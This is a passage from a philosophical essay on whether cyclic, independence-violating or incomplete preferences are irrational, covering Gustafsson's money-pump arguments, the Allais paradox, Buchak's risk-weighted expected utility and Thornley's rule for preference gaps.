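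The same problem arises for coherence. Many theorists write consistency into the idealising procedure, so that it removes any desire that does not fit with the rest. Carlsmith asks why consistency should eliminate other things a person values, when it could be one value among them. He suspects there is a good answer but does not try to give it. One of his examples suggests where to look. Francene has circular preferences among holidays in New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and she pays to trade her tickets accordingly. He supposes that if she thought about the money she was losing, she would settle on ranking New York first and Los Angeles last, although, as with Nadia's cities, other rankings would do just as well. She would change her preferences because of the loss, which she can see without knowing anything more about the cities.

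## Is it irrational to have cyclic preferences or to violate independence?

Francene's wasted money suggests an argument that circular preferences are irrational, whatever they are about. In 1955, the philosopher Donald Davidson and two colleagues published an early version in which a university dean takes bribes from a candidate who ranks three job offers in a circle. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) tries to defend every VNM axiom in a similar way.

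### The pump for a cycle

Nadia prefers Lisbon to Leeds, Leeds to Oslo and Oslo to Lisbon. Suppose she holds the Lisbon contract, and an agent charges £20 for each exchange. She pays £20 to exchange Lisbon for Oslo, £20 to exchange Oslo for Leeds, and £20 to exchange Leeds for Lisbon. She now has the contract she started with and £60 less, and the agent can repeat the three exchanges.

A sensible person might easily come to have cyclic preferences. Gustafsson describes someone who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar in her coffee and two, or between two and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar, so she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers three to one.

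The agent's scheme works only if Nadia treats each offer as if it were the last. If she knows all three are coming, she can work out what she would do at the end and reason back from there, a method called backward induction. If she had Leeds, she would pay to return to Lisbon, so accepting Leeds would leave her with Lisbon and £60 less. She would rather have Oslo, so she pays £20 for it and then stops. Nobody has exploited her, because she has paid for something she prefers to Lisbon.

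In a version that Gustafsson developed with Wlodek Rabinowicz, this kind of foresight makes Nadia pay. She again starts with Lisbon, and the agent offers to go away for £20. If she refuses, he will offer to swap Lisbon for Leeds at no charge, and if she refuses that too, he will offer to swap Lisbon for Oslo, also at no charge. She knows that she would accept Oslo at the end, so refusing Leeds would mean getting Oslo. Since she prefers Leeds to Oslo, she would accept Leeds. So if she doesn't pay now, she will end up in Leeds. She pays because she prefers Lisbon to Leeds, even with £20 less. But she could have kept Lisbon for free by refusing every offer. With a longer series of offers, the same reasoning can cost her over a million dollars, provided her preferences stay circular when the agent adds small sums to the options.

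This version also avoids the objection that backward induction may require people to keep trusting their own good sense after they have done something foolish. Nadia concludes that she should pay and end the series at once, so she needs to trust her later judgement only at points she could reach without making a mistake.

### A pump for independence

Gustafsson constructs a similar case against people who violate independence. Owen prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because he doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But he prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because he might get nothing either way and $3 million is the better prize. These preferences violate independence because adding the same one-in-three chance of nothing to both of the first two options reverses his preference between them.

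Suppose Owen already has a one-in-three chance of $3 million, which depends on a die and then a coin. If the die shows five or six, he gets nothing. If it shows four or less, he flips the coin for the $3 million. A dealer tells him in advance about everything that could happen:

- Before the roll, the dealer offers to leave Owen alone for $100.
  - If Owen pays, the die and the coin settle the rest.
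  - If Owen refuses, the dealer rolls the die.
    - On a five or six, Owen gets nothing.
    - On a four or less, the dealer offers him $1 million in place of the coin flip.
      - If Owen accepts, he gets $1 million.
      - If Owen refuses, he flips the coin for $3 million.

If Owen reaches the offer of $1 million, he will accept it, since he prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million. Refusing to pay at the start therefore gives him a two-in-three chance of $1 million. He would rather pay $100 for a one-in-three chance of $3 million, so he pays. But if he had refused both offers, he would have won the same prize however the die and coin fell, and he would still have the $100.

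The argument assumes that Owen knows the whole tree in advance and that his preferences do not change along the way. It also assumes that he uses backward induction and trusts himself to choose rationally at any point he can reach without a mistake. Finally, it assumes that at each point he considers only what he can still get, ignoring what he planned or turned down earlier. Gustafsson calls this last assumption decision-tree separability.

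We need several more premises to show that Owen's preferences are irrational. He must be willing to pay at least a small amount to get what he prefers. It must be irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. The series of offers must be possible, though it need not be likely. And preferences must be irrational if some possible situation would force a person who has them to be irrational, even if that situation never arises.

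This pump works only against people like Owen, whose preference reverses. Independence also rules out preferring one option to another and then becoming indifferent when the same third option is mixed into both. To show that this is irrational, Gustafsson has to assume completeness, transitivity, and that making one of the possible prizes worse makes a lottery worse.

### Is avoiding exploitation just one aim among others?

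Dealers who exploit such preferences are rare, and most people have more important things to do than guard against them. Derek Parfit pointed out that circular preferences could also have good effects, and John Halstead noted that bad practical results need not show irrationality. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, suggested that competition among exploiters would bring the price down.

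Gustafsson answers that the victims would still lose their money, and that his argument is not about whether circular preferences are useful. The £20 matters because Nadia herself prefers Lisbon with the £20 to Lisbon without it. If she didn't care about money, the agent could take something she did care about instead.

This seems a good answer to someone who says that she has more important aims than protecting her savings. Everything else she cares about is the same whether she keeps Lisbon for nothing or pays £20 for it, so her other aims give her no reason to pay. The answer is less convincing against someone who asks why a problem that arises only in strange situations should matter in ordinary ones. Gustafsson says that whether a person is rational should not depend on which situations she happens to meet. That is plausible if irrationality is a kind of inconsistency, since inconsistent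 instructions are inconsistent even if nobody follows them, but less so if being rational means being good at getting what one wants in the actual world.

Other critics say that money-pump arguments prove too much. A person could face an endless series of offers, each giving her a little more money than the last, but have to return everything and pay a penalty if she accepts them all. Each offer looks worth accepting, so even someone with ordinary preferences seems bound to lose. Gustafsson replies that if she expected to accept every later offer, she would see that accepting the first would lead to the penalty and would decline it. Rationality therefore can't require her to accept them all. She may have to pass up a sure gain at some point, but she can avoid paying for what she could have kept for free.

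### Sticking to a plan

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen argued that transitivity and independence follow from several conditions that each seem plausible but can conflict with one another. He defended resolute choice, which means adopting a plan and carrying it out even when one would have chosen differently without it. The book's chapter *Connections* presents this as a practical solution for people who evaluate options in a way that can't be reconciled with expected utility. A resolute Owen plans to refuse both offers and then does so, and a resolute Nadia keeps Lisbon and her £20 in the same way.

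But when the die shows a three and the dealer offers Owen a million, he may still prefer to take it. If he then turns it down, he is choosing against his own preference, which Gustafsson considers irrational. Owen might reply that the plan is still serving him well, because he preferred it to anything he could have expected without it. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but no longer applies, because Owen can now have a certain million, which he prefers to carrying on.

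Adopting the plan may have changed what Owen prefers. Gustafsson counts this as a success for the argument, since Owen has escaped only by giving up the preferences it was meant to criticise. Alternatively, the plan may have made him unable to accept the million, but people can usually break their plans. Odysseus couldn't go to the Sirens because he was tied to the mast, and Owen's decision tree doesn't include an option of binding himself.

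Owen could also have a second-order desire to be steadfast. Gustafsson replies that his preferences over outcomes should already include everything he cares about, so if steadfastness matters to him, the tree has described his outcomes wrongly. (A milder policy is to stick to a plan unless one prefers to abandon it. This doesn't help Owen or Nadia, but it does matter for people who leave some options unranked.)

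Johanna Thoma argues that a money-pump argument fails if it relies on two different standards of success. Owen meets the first if, at each moment, he gets what he then prefers among the options still open. He meets the second if he does well by his preferences over everything that was open to him at the start. The first standard supports backward induction, but the complaint that he wasted $100 relies on the second. Gustafsson replies that a rational person can accept both, because they never conflict for someone whose preferences satisfy the axioms.

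That shows obeying the axioms is one way to meet both standards, but not that everyone has to meet both. A resolute person gives up only the choice-by-choice standard, and he ends up $100 better off than an otherwise identical person who keeps it. I don't think Gustafsson's replies to resolute choice settle this, because they mostly assume that a person should consider only what he can still get.

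Circular preferences also cause a problem that doesn't depend on planning. If Nadia has to make a single, final choice among the three contracts, then whichever she picks, there is another she prefers and could have had. Owen doesn't have this problem, because he clearly prefers refusing both offers to every other plan open to him at the start. So someone who accepts resolute choice can still think Nadia's preferences are irrational, but needs another reason to say the same of Owen's.

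### The Allais paradox

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate independence. Suppose someone will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Mixed gamble | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 11 per cent chance | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
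| 10 per cent chance | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer the sure million to the mixed gamble because it removes any risk of getting nothing. But they prefer the 10 per cent chance of $5 million to the 11 per cent chance of $1 million, because they will probably get nothing either way and $5 million is a much better prize. Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 give the same result whichever option they take, and the two choices are identical on tickets 1 to 11.

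No utility function fits this pattern. Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring the sure million to the mixed gamble requires

u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring the 10 per cent chance to the 11 per cent chance requires

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0),

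and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

The two results contradict each other whatever the utilities are, so saying that an extra million matters less to someone who already has one doesn't remove the contradiction.

Expected utility theory can explain caution about money only by supposing that extra money is worth less to people the more they have. Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* compares two people who prefer $50 to an even chance of $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory has to treat Bob as if he, like Alice, valued the second $50 less.

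This leads to strange conclusions when the stakes are higher. The economist Matthew Rabin considered a person who, however rich she is, turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If she turns it down only because extra money matters less to her the more she has, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount at all, which hardly anyone would do. In *On Risk and Rationality*, Armendt takes Rabin's result as strong evidence that the declining value of money can't fully explain plausible attitudes to risk.

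### Giving risk a weight of its own

Buchak proposes a theory that can tell Alice and Bob apart. To value a gamble, start with the utility of its worst outcome. Then add each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well. For outcomes x₁, x₂ and x₃, ordered from worst to best, the risk-weighted expected utility is

u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)],

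where p₂ is the chance of getting x₂ or better and p₃ is the chance of getting x₃. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, notes that the weight an outcome receives depends both on its own probability and on the chance of something strictly better.

If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person is more cautious, and a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter as much as a certain improvement. Bob would value a 50% chance of $100 at $25, even though each extra dollar is worth the same to him.

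The same function fits the Allais choices. Let nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2. The sure million has a value of 1. The mixed gamble gives a 99 per cent chance of at least $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, so its value is

0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901.

The 11 per cent chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, and the 10 per cent chance of $5 million is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. So this person takes the sure million in one choice and the 10 per cent chance in the other, as many people do. Someone with the same utilities who maximised expected utility would take the riskier option both times, since its expected utility is 1.09 against 1 in the first choice and 0.20 against 0.11 in the second.

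The explanation is that an extra percentage point of probability does not always add the same weight. Raising a chance from 10 to 11 per cent increases its weight by 0.0021, but raising it from 99 to 100 per cent increases its weight by 0.0199, more than nine times as much.

None of this shows that the Allais choices are reasonable. Ahmed remarks in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that a mismatch between the standard theory and people's actual choices may be irrelevant to how they ought to choose.

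Buchak argues that the choices are reasonable, starting from the idea that decision theory is about taking the means to one's ends. To do that, a person has to know how much she wants various things and how likely each action is to bring them about. She also has to decide how readily to give up a secure, moderate result for the chance of a better one. Two people could agree on the value and probability of every prize and still decide this differently. Expected utility theory allows only one answer, r(p) = p. Buchak sees no more reason why rationality should require one attitude to risk than one set of desires.

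One reply is that people who maximise expected utility do better in the long run. If someone faces the same gamble over and over, she is almost certain to get more utility in total this way than by any other rule. But hardly anyone is offered a million dollars over and over. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also notes that the argument does not apply when a loss prevents someone from playing again. Suppose an investor repeatedly puts all her money into startups that each have a one-in-five chance of paying back ten times the investment. Each investment pays back twice what she put in on average, but after ten rounds she is almost certainly bankrupt.

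Gustafsson has a stronger reply, a money pump for anyone with the common Allais preferences. Suppose Maya has these preferences and holds a ticket that depends on a fair coin. Heads gives her the 11 per cent chance of $1 million, and tails gives her the mixed gamble. After the flip, a dealer will offer to replace her gamble for a $20 fee. She will pay for the 10 per cent chance of $5 million if the coin landed heads, and for the sure million if it landed tails.

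Before the flip, however, the exchanges make no difference to her overall chances. With or without them, she has a 50 per cent chance of $1 million, a 5 per cent chance of $5 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing. So if the dealer offers to go away for $10 before the flip, she will pay, since otherwise she will spend $20 on the exchanges. She could have had the same chances for nothing by refusing every offer.

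Buchak can't easily object to the way this argument treats risk. It relies only on the principle that the same chances are better with a smaller fee, which her theory accepts if a greater chance of a better prize always improves a gamble. Her defenders could say that Maya should plan to refuse the exchanges and then do so, as McClennen would advise. Otherwise, they have to accept that a reasonable person will sometimes pay a fee like this.

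Another objection is that even the sure million has uncertain long-term results. Maya might spend it on a house she loves or lose it in a bad divorce. If an outcome has to include how her life goes afterwards, the sure million is also a gamble, and it is no longer clear that Buchak's theory favours it. On one natural description of the longer-term outcomes, the theory even favours taking the risk. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) responds to critics of how her theory handles the Allais choices.

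### Risks that nothing can outweigh

Money pumps give less support to continuity. Gustafsson imagines someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of sudden death to get the second bar. If she had two bars and a tiny risk of death, she would pay a small fixed sum, say ten cents, to remove the risk, whether it was one in a million or one in a trillion. A dealer can therefore take her money in return for almost nothing.

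But he does have to give her something, because she no longer faces the risk. Gustafsson says that this is only almost a money pump, and that the principle it relies on may be less plausible than the one against paying for what you could keep for free. If she thinks death is infinitely worse than missing a candy bar, ten cents seems a reasonable price for even a tiny reduction in the risk. Gustafsson calls it fanatical to pay any finite amount for an arbitrarily small change in the odds, but concedes in a note that an infinite difference in preference might justify doing so. Kacper Kowalczyk has also described preferences that violate only continuity and that nobody can exploit for a sure loss.

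### When are two outcomes different?

All these arguments depend on how we describe the outcomes. In an example of Mark Machina's, a mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather flip a coin for it than give it to either child directly. If we describe the outcomes only as Abbie getting the treat or Ben getting it, her preference violates expected utility theory, because an average of two utilities can't be higher than both. But she cares about fairness, and Abbie getting the treat after a fair coin flip is a different outcome from Abbie getting it because her mother chose her.

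We can redescribe the Allais choices in the same way. Getting nothing after turning down a sure million may be worse than getting nothing after taking a long shot. Suppose the first outcome has a utility of −20, and the other utilities stay at 0, 1 and 2. The mixed gamble then has an expected utility of 0.89 + 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.89, which is less than the 1 from the sure million. The 10 per cent chance still beats the 11 per cent chance by 0.20 to 0.11, so the common preferences maximise expected utility.

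But redescribing outcomes in this way can make any preferences satisfy the axioms. Nadia could say that Lisbon when the alternative is Leeds is a different outcome from Lisbon when the alternative is Oslo, and her preferences would no longer form a cycle. The philosopher John Broome argued that the axioms would rule out nothing without some limit on such redescriptions. He proposed treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson uses a similar rule, on which outcomes are the same exactly when rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them.

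For example, suppose a man would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home when those are his only options, because staying at home would then be cowardly. It is reasonable to care about being a coward, so staying at home instead of visiting Rome and staying at home instead of mountaineering are different outcomes, and his preferences are not circular. Nadia would need a similar reason to count Lisbon as two different outcomes, beyond the fact that the alternatives are different.

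The dispute about resolute choice also depends on this question. Owen could say that he cares about keeping to his plans, or about not being money pumped, and include this in his outcomes. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about either for its own sake. On his view, having made a plan is not in itself a reason to carry it out, and a chance that has already gone is a sunk cost. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* is more permissive and says that wanting predictability is not incoherent. If someone dislikes taking avoidable risks, her outcomes should include whether she took one.

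People who agree with Hume about fundamental desires will find it hard to accept Gustafsson's limits. But the axioms need some limits of this kind, so anyone who calls Owen or Maya irrational is relying on both the axioms and a view about what people may reasonably care about.

Redescription also creates a problem for people who want to keep the axioms. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that it can make the required lotteries impossible. If one outcome is that Abbie gets the treat without any chance process, no lottery can have that outcome as a prize, because a lottery is a chance process. Completeness would then require the mother to have preferences about options that could not exist. We could also no longer measure her utilities by offering her gambles, which is how we got Nadia's 0.7 for Leeds.

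If we agree on how to describe the outcomes and one of these arguments succeeds, someone with the common Allais preferences has to change at least one of them, but independence doesn't determine which. Set the utility of getting nothing at 0. She should then take the sure million and the 11 per cent chance if $5 million is worth less than 1.1 times as much to her as $1 million, and the mixed gamble and the 10 per cent chance if it is worth more. She can't work out which is true from her present preferences, because preferring the sure million implies that $5 million is worth less than 1.1 times as much, and preferring the 10 per cent chance implies that it is worth more.

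## Is it irrational to leave some options unranked?

Nadia could break her circle by giving up any one of its three preferences, and Owen could satisfy independence by changing one of his two. A person with a preference gap has no conflicting preferences to give up, and she can satisfy completeness only by forming a preference between the two options or becoming indifferent between them. Anyone who wants idealised preferences to be complete therefore has to add to what the person wants and explain where the additions come from.

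If Nadia dropped her preference for Oslo over Lisbon and left the two unranked, her preferences would no longer form a circle, but they would be incomplete. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires neither completeness nor, therefore, transitivity. It requires only that if a person likes each option in a series at least as much as the next, she does not prefer the last to the first. By this standard Nadia could leave Oslo and Lisbon unranked, but the VNM axioms would require her to rank Lisbon above Oslo.

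Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves conceded that a person may not always be able to decide which of two options she prefers, as Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) recall in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*. They thought a theory without the completeness axiom was possible, though "more complicated and less satisfactory". Aumann (1962) developed such a theory in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He thought that other axioms also describe real people badly, but that completeness was hard to accept even as a norm.

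### Telling a gap from indifference

Suppose Ines can become a lawyer or a clarinettist, the two careers in an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. After months of thought, she prefers neither. She may be indifferent, which completeness allows, or she may have a gap in her preferences. We can't tell which from her choice, because she has to choose something and might toss a coin in either case.

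A small improvement can reveal it. Offer her the law job with $500 a year more, which she naturally prefers to the original law job. Call the original job A, the better-paid one A⁺ and the clarinet B. By transitivity,

if A ∼ B and A⁺ ≻ A, then A⁺ ≻ B.

If Ines had been indifferent between the two careers, the extra money would have made her prefer the law job. If she still has no preference between the better-paid law job and the clarinet, she has a gap in her preferences. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) illustrates the difference with two examples. One more bill in either pot settles a choice between two pots of ten dollar bills, but adding a dollar to a Fabergé egg may not settle a choice between the egg and a long-lost wedding album.

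A person's preferences can cover a pair of options they have never considered. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one compared them, much as a calculator can add numbers that nobody has typed in yet. This answers the complaint that completeness requires an impossible amount of thinking. It doesn't remove the gap in Ines's preferences, because she has compared the options and still doesn't rank them.

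### Why some comparisons are hard

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes several explanations of such cases. Raz thinks that neither career is better and that they are not equally good. In his view, reason supports both, so Ines would be justified in choosing either. He also thinks that some relationships depend on a refusal to compare. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks a person who took the money would not be acting against reason, so he doesn't explain the indignation by saying that companionship is worth more than money. But he thinks that someone who doesn't regard the two as incommensurable is not capable of that kind of companionship. If he is right, an adviser who filled this gap in a person's preferences by putting a price on companionship would damage the marriage.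 Ruth Chang objects that incommensurability then seems to depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two careers can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. They are then "on a par", which she counts as a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. To support this, she compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity and imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. Chang thinks that one small difference in quality can't make two artists incomparable if they were comparable before, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. (Arguments that proceed by small steps need care, since pulling out a single hair never seems to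 make a man bald.)

Other philosophers, including John Broome, suspect that these cases involve only vagueness. Perhaps one of the three ordinary relations holds between the careers but it is indeterminate which, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. Or there may be a definite answer that Ines doesn't know.

These views are about the value of the careers, but completeness is a condition on preferences. Wlodek Rabinowicz connects the two by saying that options are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. On that view, Ines could prefer law and an equally reasonable friend could prefer the clarinet, and parity gives neither of them a reason to leave the two careers unranked. Gustafsson has replied that if Chang's argument works for values, it should work for preferences too.

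### Several utility functions instead of one

No single utility function can represent Ines's preferences. The clarinet would need the same utility as both the original law job and the better-paid one, but those two jobs have different utilities. *Why Not Subagents?*, an online essay, makes the same point about pizza toppings.

Dubra and colleagues use a set of utility functions, U. A person likes lottery p at least as much as lottery q exactly when all the functions agree:

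p ≿ q if and only if EU(p) ≥ EU(q) for every u in U.

Transitive preferences can be represented by a set of utility functions if and only if they satisfy independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity. The proof needs a technical condition on the prizes, which any finite list of prizes meets. So a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem holds without completeness, with several utility functions in place of one.

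Two functions are enough for Ines:

| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 6 | 4 |
| Law with $500 more | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| Clarinet | 4 | 6 |

Both functions rank the better-paid law job above the other, so she prefers it. But u₁ ranks both law jobs above the clarinet and u₂ ranks them below it, so she has a gap between the clarinet and each law job. A large enough raise would close the gap. If every further $500 adds 0.1 to both scores, a law job that pays $10,000 more than the original scores 8 and 6. It then ties with the clarinet on u₂ and scores higher on u₁, so she prefers the law job.

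The functions also help with a puzzle about risk due to Caspar Hare. Suppose one plan gives Ines the law job if a fair coin lands heads and the clarinet if it lands tails, with $500 extra in either case. A second plan gives her the clarinet on heads and the law job on tails, with nothing extra. Whichever way the coin lands, she has no preference between what the two plans give her. Yet the first plan offers the same chance of each career and more money. If $500 adds 0.1 to the value of the clarinet as well, both functions give the first plan 5.1 and the second 5, so she should prefer the first, as Hare also concluded. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, state the opposing principles. One requires her to prefer a gamble to another if it gives the same chances of outcomes she prefers. The other lets her have no preference between the plans because she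 has none between their outcomes, whichever way the coin lands.

Aumann had looked for a single function that respects every preference a person has. The average of u₁ and u₂ does this for Ines, giving 5 to law, 5.1 to the better-paid law job and 5 to the clarinet. But it also ranks the better-paid law job above the clarinet, which Ines doesn't, and the three averages don't show which pairs she leaves unranked.

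### A pump against gaps

In 1997 Chang described a money pump for people like Ines. Suppose Ines holds a contract for the better-paid law job. A recruiter offers her the clarinet contract in exchange, and since she has no preference between them, she may accept. He then offers her the original, lower-paid law job in exchange for the clarinet contract, and again she may accept. She now earns $500 a year less than she would have under her first contract.

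Ines's preferences permit these exchanges but don't require them, whereas Nadia's and Owen's preferences required them to pay. If Ines stops after the first exchange, the recruiter has gained nothing at her expense. Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor scheme. He argues that she should refuse the first exchange, because it could leave her with something worse than her contract and can't lead to anything she prefers to it. He then constructs a pump that uses this caution to force her to pay.

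Suppose Ines holds the original law contract, and sums of $100 or $200 are too small to settle the choice between law and the clarinet. She knows that the recruiter will make these offers in order, stopping when she accepts one:

1. He will go away for $100.
2. He will go away for $200.
3. He will exchange her law contract for the clarinet contract.
4. He will exchange her law contract for the clarinet contract with $100 less pay.

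If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the law job without paying anything. But at the fourth offer she might accept or refuse, because she has no preference between the outcomes. Refusing the third could therefore leave her with the clarinet and $100 less, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to the clarinet at full pay, so she would accept the third. Knowing this, she would see the second offer as a choice between law with $200 less and the clarinet, and she might take either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with law and $200 less, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to law with $100 less, so she accepts it and pays the $100.

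### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley proposes that people with gaps in their preferences should never choose an option they like less than one they have already turned down. In Chang's pump, Ines may exchange the better-paid law job for the clarinet, but she then refuses the original law job. In Gustafsson's pump, if she has turned down the clarinet at full pay, she won't accept it for $100 less. She can safely refuse all four offers and keep the law job.

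The rule never makes her act against her preferences if they are transitive, she knows the offers in advance and she can reason backward from the last choice. Suppose she turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule excludes B because she likes it less than A. This would go against her preferences only if she liked C even less than B. But then she would like both B and C less than A, and she would have foreseen this and taken A.

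Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves similar results for a related rule, including for decisions that involve chance. Petersen and Thornley were both writing about AI, but people can follow these rules too. Thornley was answering the claim that advanced systems will have to maximise expected utility to avoid such losses.

Gustafsson objects, as he does to resolute choice, that what Ines has already given up should not affect her choice now. Once only the clarinet and the original law job remain, she may follow the rule, but he sees nothing irrational in breaking it, because she has no preference between the two.

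He goes further and says she should pay the recruiter even if she is certain she would keep to the rule. He argues that if she carried on and then broke it, her choices taken together would be irrational. Her last choice would fit her preferences, so the fault must lie in an earlier one, and whether an earlier choice was rational can't depend on what she actually does later. This conclusion is hard to accept, because if Ines has good reason to expect that she will refuse the worse clarinet contract, she has no reason to pay $100 to protect herself from accepting it.

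The sunk-cost objection is also less convincing here than it was against Owen. To stick to his plan, Owen has to turn down a million dollars that he wants. Ines only needs a way to choose when she prefers neither option, and using her earlier choices is no more arbitrary than tossing a coin. The pump doesn't show that gaps are irrational unless it is irrational to use past choices even to break ties, and Gustafsson's argument about sunk costs doesn't seem strong enough to establish that.

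Broome argues that when Ines chooses the clarinet over the better-paid law job, she has in effect also chosen it over every worse law job. She can change her mind later, and even if she ends up worse off, Broome doesn't think this must be irrational, provided she disowns her earlier decision. It would be puzzling only if she endorsed both decisions at once.

However, Thornley's rule has drawbacks. Two people with the same preferences who are offered the same contracts may have to choose differently because of what each turned down years ago. The rule also depends on foresight. If offers come as a surprise, everything still available to Ines may be worse than something she has refused, and then she can't follow the rule.

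Ines may also end up acting as though she had no gap. Once she has given up the better-paid law job for the clarinet, she will always refuse the original law job, just as someone who preferred the clarinet would. Petersen compares her to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it sets off, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as easily have gone the other way. When unforeseen options appear, following his rule can fill some gaps in practice, but he proves a limit on how many. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the proposal only moves all the gap-filling to the first step. Even if that is right, Ines may still have no preference between the careers, because the objection is about how she behaves.

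Rejecting completeness also weakens the case for other axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and the full version of independence depend on it. His money pumps against circular preferences and reversals like Owen's don't require completeness.

### What an idealiser should do with a gap

One policy is to fill the gap arbitrarily, by choosing weights for u₁ and u₂ and adding the weighted scores. Any positive weights will preserve all of Ines's existing preferences. With three quarters of the weight on u₁, law scores 5.5 and the clarinet 4.5, and with one quarter the scores are reversed. Even equal weights, which may look neutral, depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling every number in u₂ doesn't change the preferences that the two functions represent, but the averages become 7 for law, 7.15 for the better-paid law job and 8 for the clarinet.

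The result satisfies the axioms, but the added preference is Ines's only because someone assigned it to her. Nothing she cares about explains why law came first. The weights also determine how strong the preference is. With law at 5.5 and the clarinet at 4.5, she would have to turn down the clarinet unless it paid at least $5,000 a year more. Someone using these numbers to judge her welfare would conclude that law was worth that much more to her, even though the figure came entirely from the weights. If Ines has to decide, she can pick a career without acquiring a preference for it.

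Further reflection works better if ignorance caused the gap. If she learns that orchestral players spend most of their working lives travelling, and then prefers law, that preference is as much hers as any other informed desire. But reflection can also create gaps, for example by showing her the attractions of an option she had dismissed. And if she already knows the facts and keeps thinking until one career happens to seem better, she might have reached the opposite preference a week later.

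Chang thinks reflection can also end in a commitment. On her view, when two options are on a par, a person can create a new reason to choose one by committing herself to it. If Ines commits herself to the clarinet and comes to prefer it, the preference is her own because she made the commitment. But then nobody else can rank the options for her. A theorist who works out what an ideal Ines would commit to is only predicting a commitment that the actual Ines has not made.

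The remaining policy is to leave the two careers unranked. Every preference in the corrected ranking then comes from something Ines wants, but no single number represents how much she wants each career. Some measures of welfare can work without one. If a justified choice must be at least as good as every alternative, she can't justify choosing either career. Amartya Sen requires only that no available option be better, in which case she may choose either.

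It seems best for an adviser to leave the gap in Ines's preferences, at least until she learns something new or commits herself. He can tell her to insist on the extra $500 if she goes into law, but her preferences give him no basis for telling her to become a lawyer.

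## Do people want their choices to obey the axioms?

An adviser could ask Maya whether she wants to satisfy independence, instead of arguing with her about her Allais choices. If she does, he can help her change one of the choices without imposing a theory on her. Leonard Savage faced this question himself. At a conference in Paris in 1952, Allais, who was attacking Savage's version of expected utility theory, gave him a pair of choices of this kind, and Savage's answers violated his own theory. He thought it over, reversed one of his preferences and concluded that he had corrected an error. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, quote his remark that preferences are subjective and so in one sense can't be wrong, but "in a different, more subtle sense they can be".

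In 2010 the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed that researchers put other people in Savage's position. In his test, as described in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026), someone learns what an axiom requires and how her choices violate it. Her choices were irrational by her own standards if she then wants to change them, and rational for her if she stands by them. The same choices can therefore be rational for one person and irrational for another.

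The test is hard to carry out. A person may stand by her choices only because she didn't follow the explanation, and Gilboa would count her as rational too. Someone else may change her choices because she thinks the experimenter wants her to.

Whether people want their choices to obey the axioms doesn't settle whether rationality requires independence. Gustafsson's money pump against Maya works equally well whether or not she likes its conclusion. But if she understands the change that would make her preferences coherent and wants it, she is correcting herself. If she doesn't want it, anyone who makes it anyway needs some other reason to call the resulting preferences hers.

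### Arguing with people about independence

In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon talked participants through their violations of several axioms and let them change their choices. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky ran a more structured test in 1974. They gave 29 people Allais-type choices, showed them an argument for choosing differently, and asked them to choose again. The most common pattern of choices still violated independence. But the sample was small and no money was at stake.

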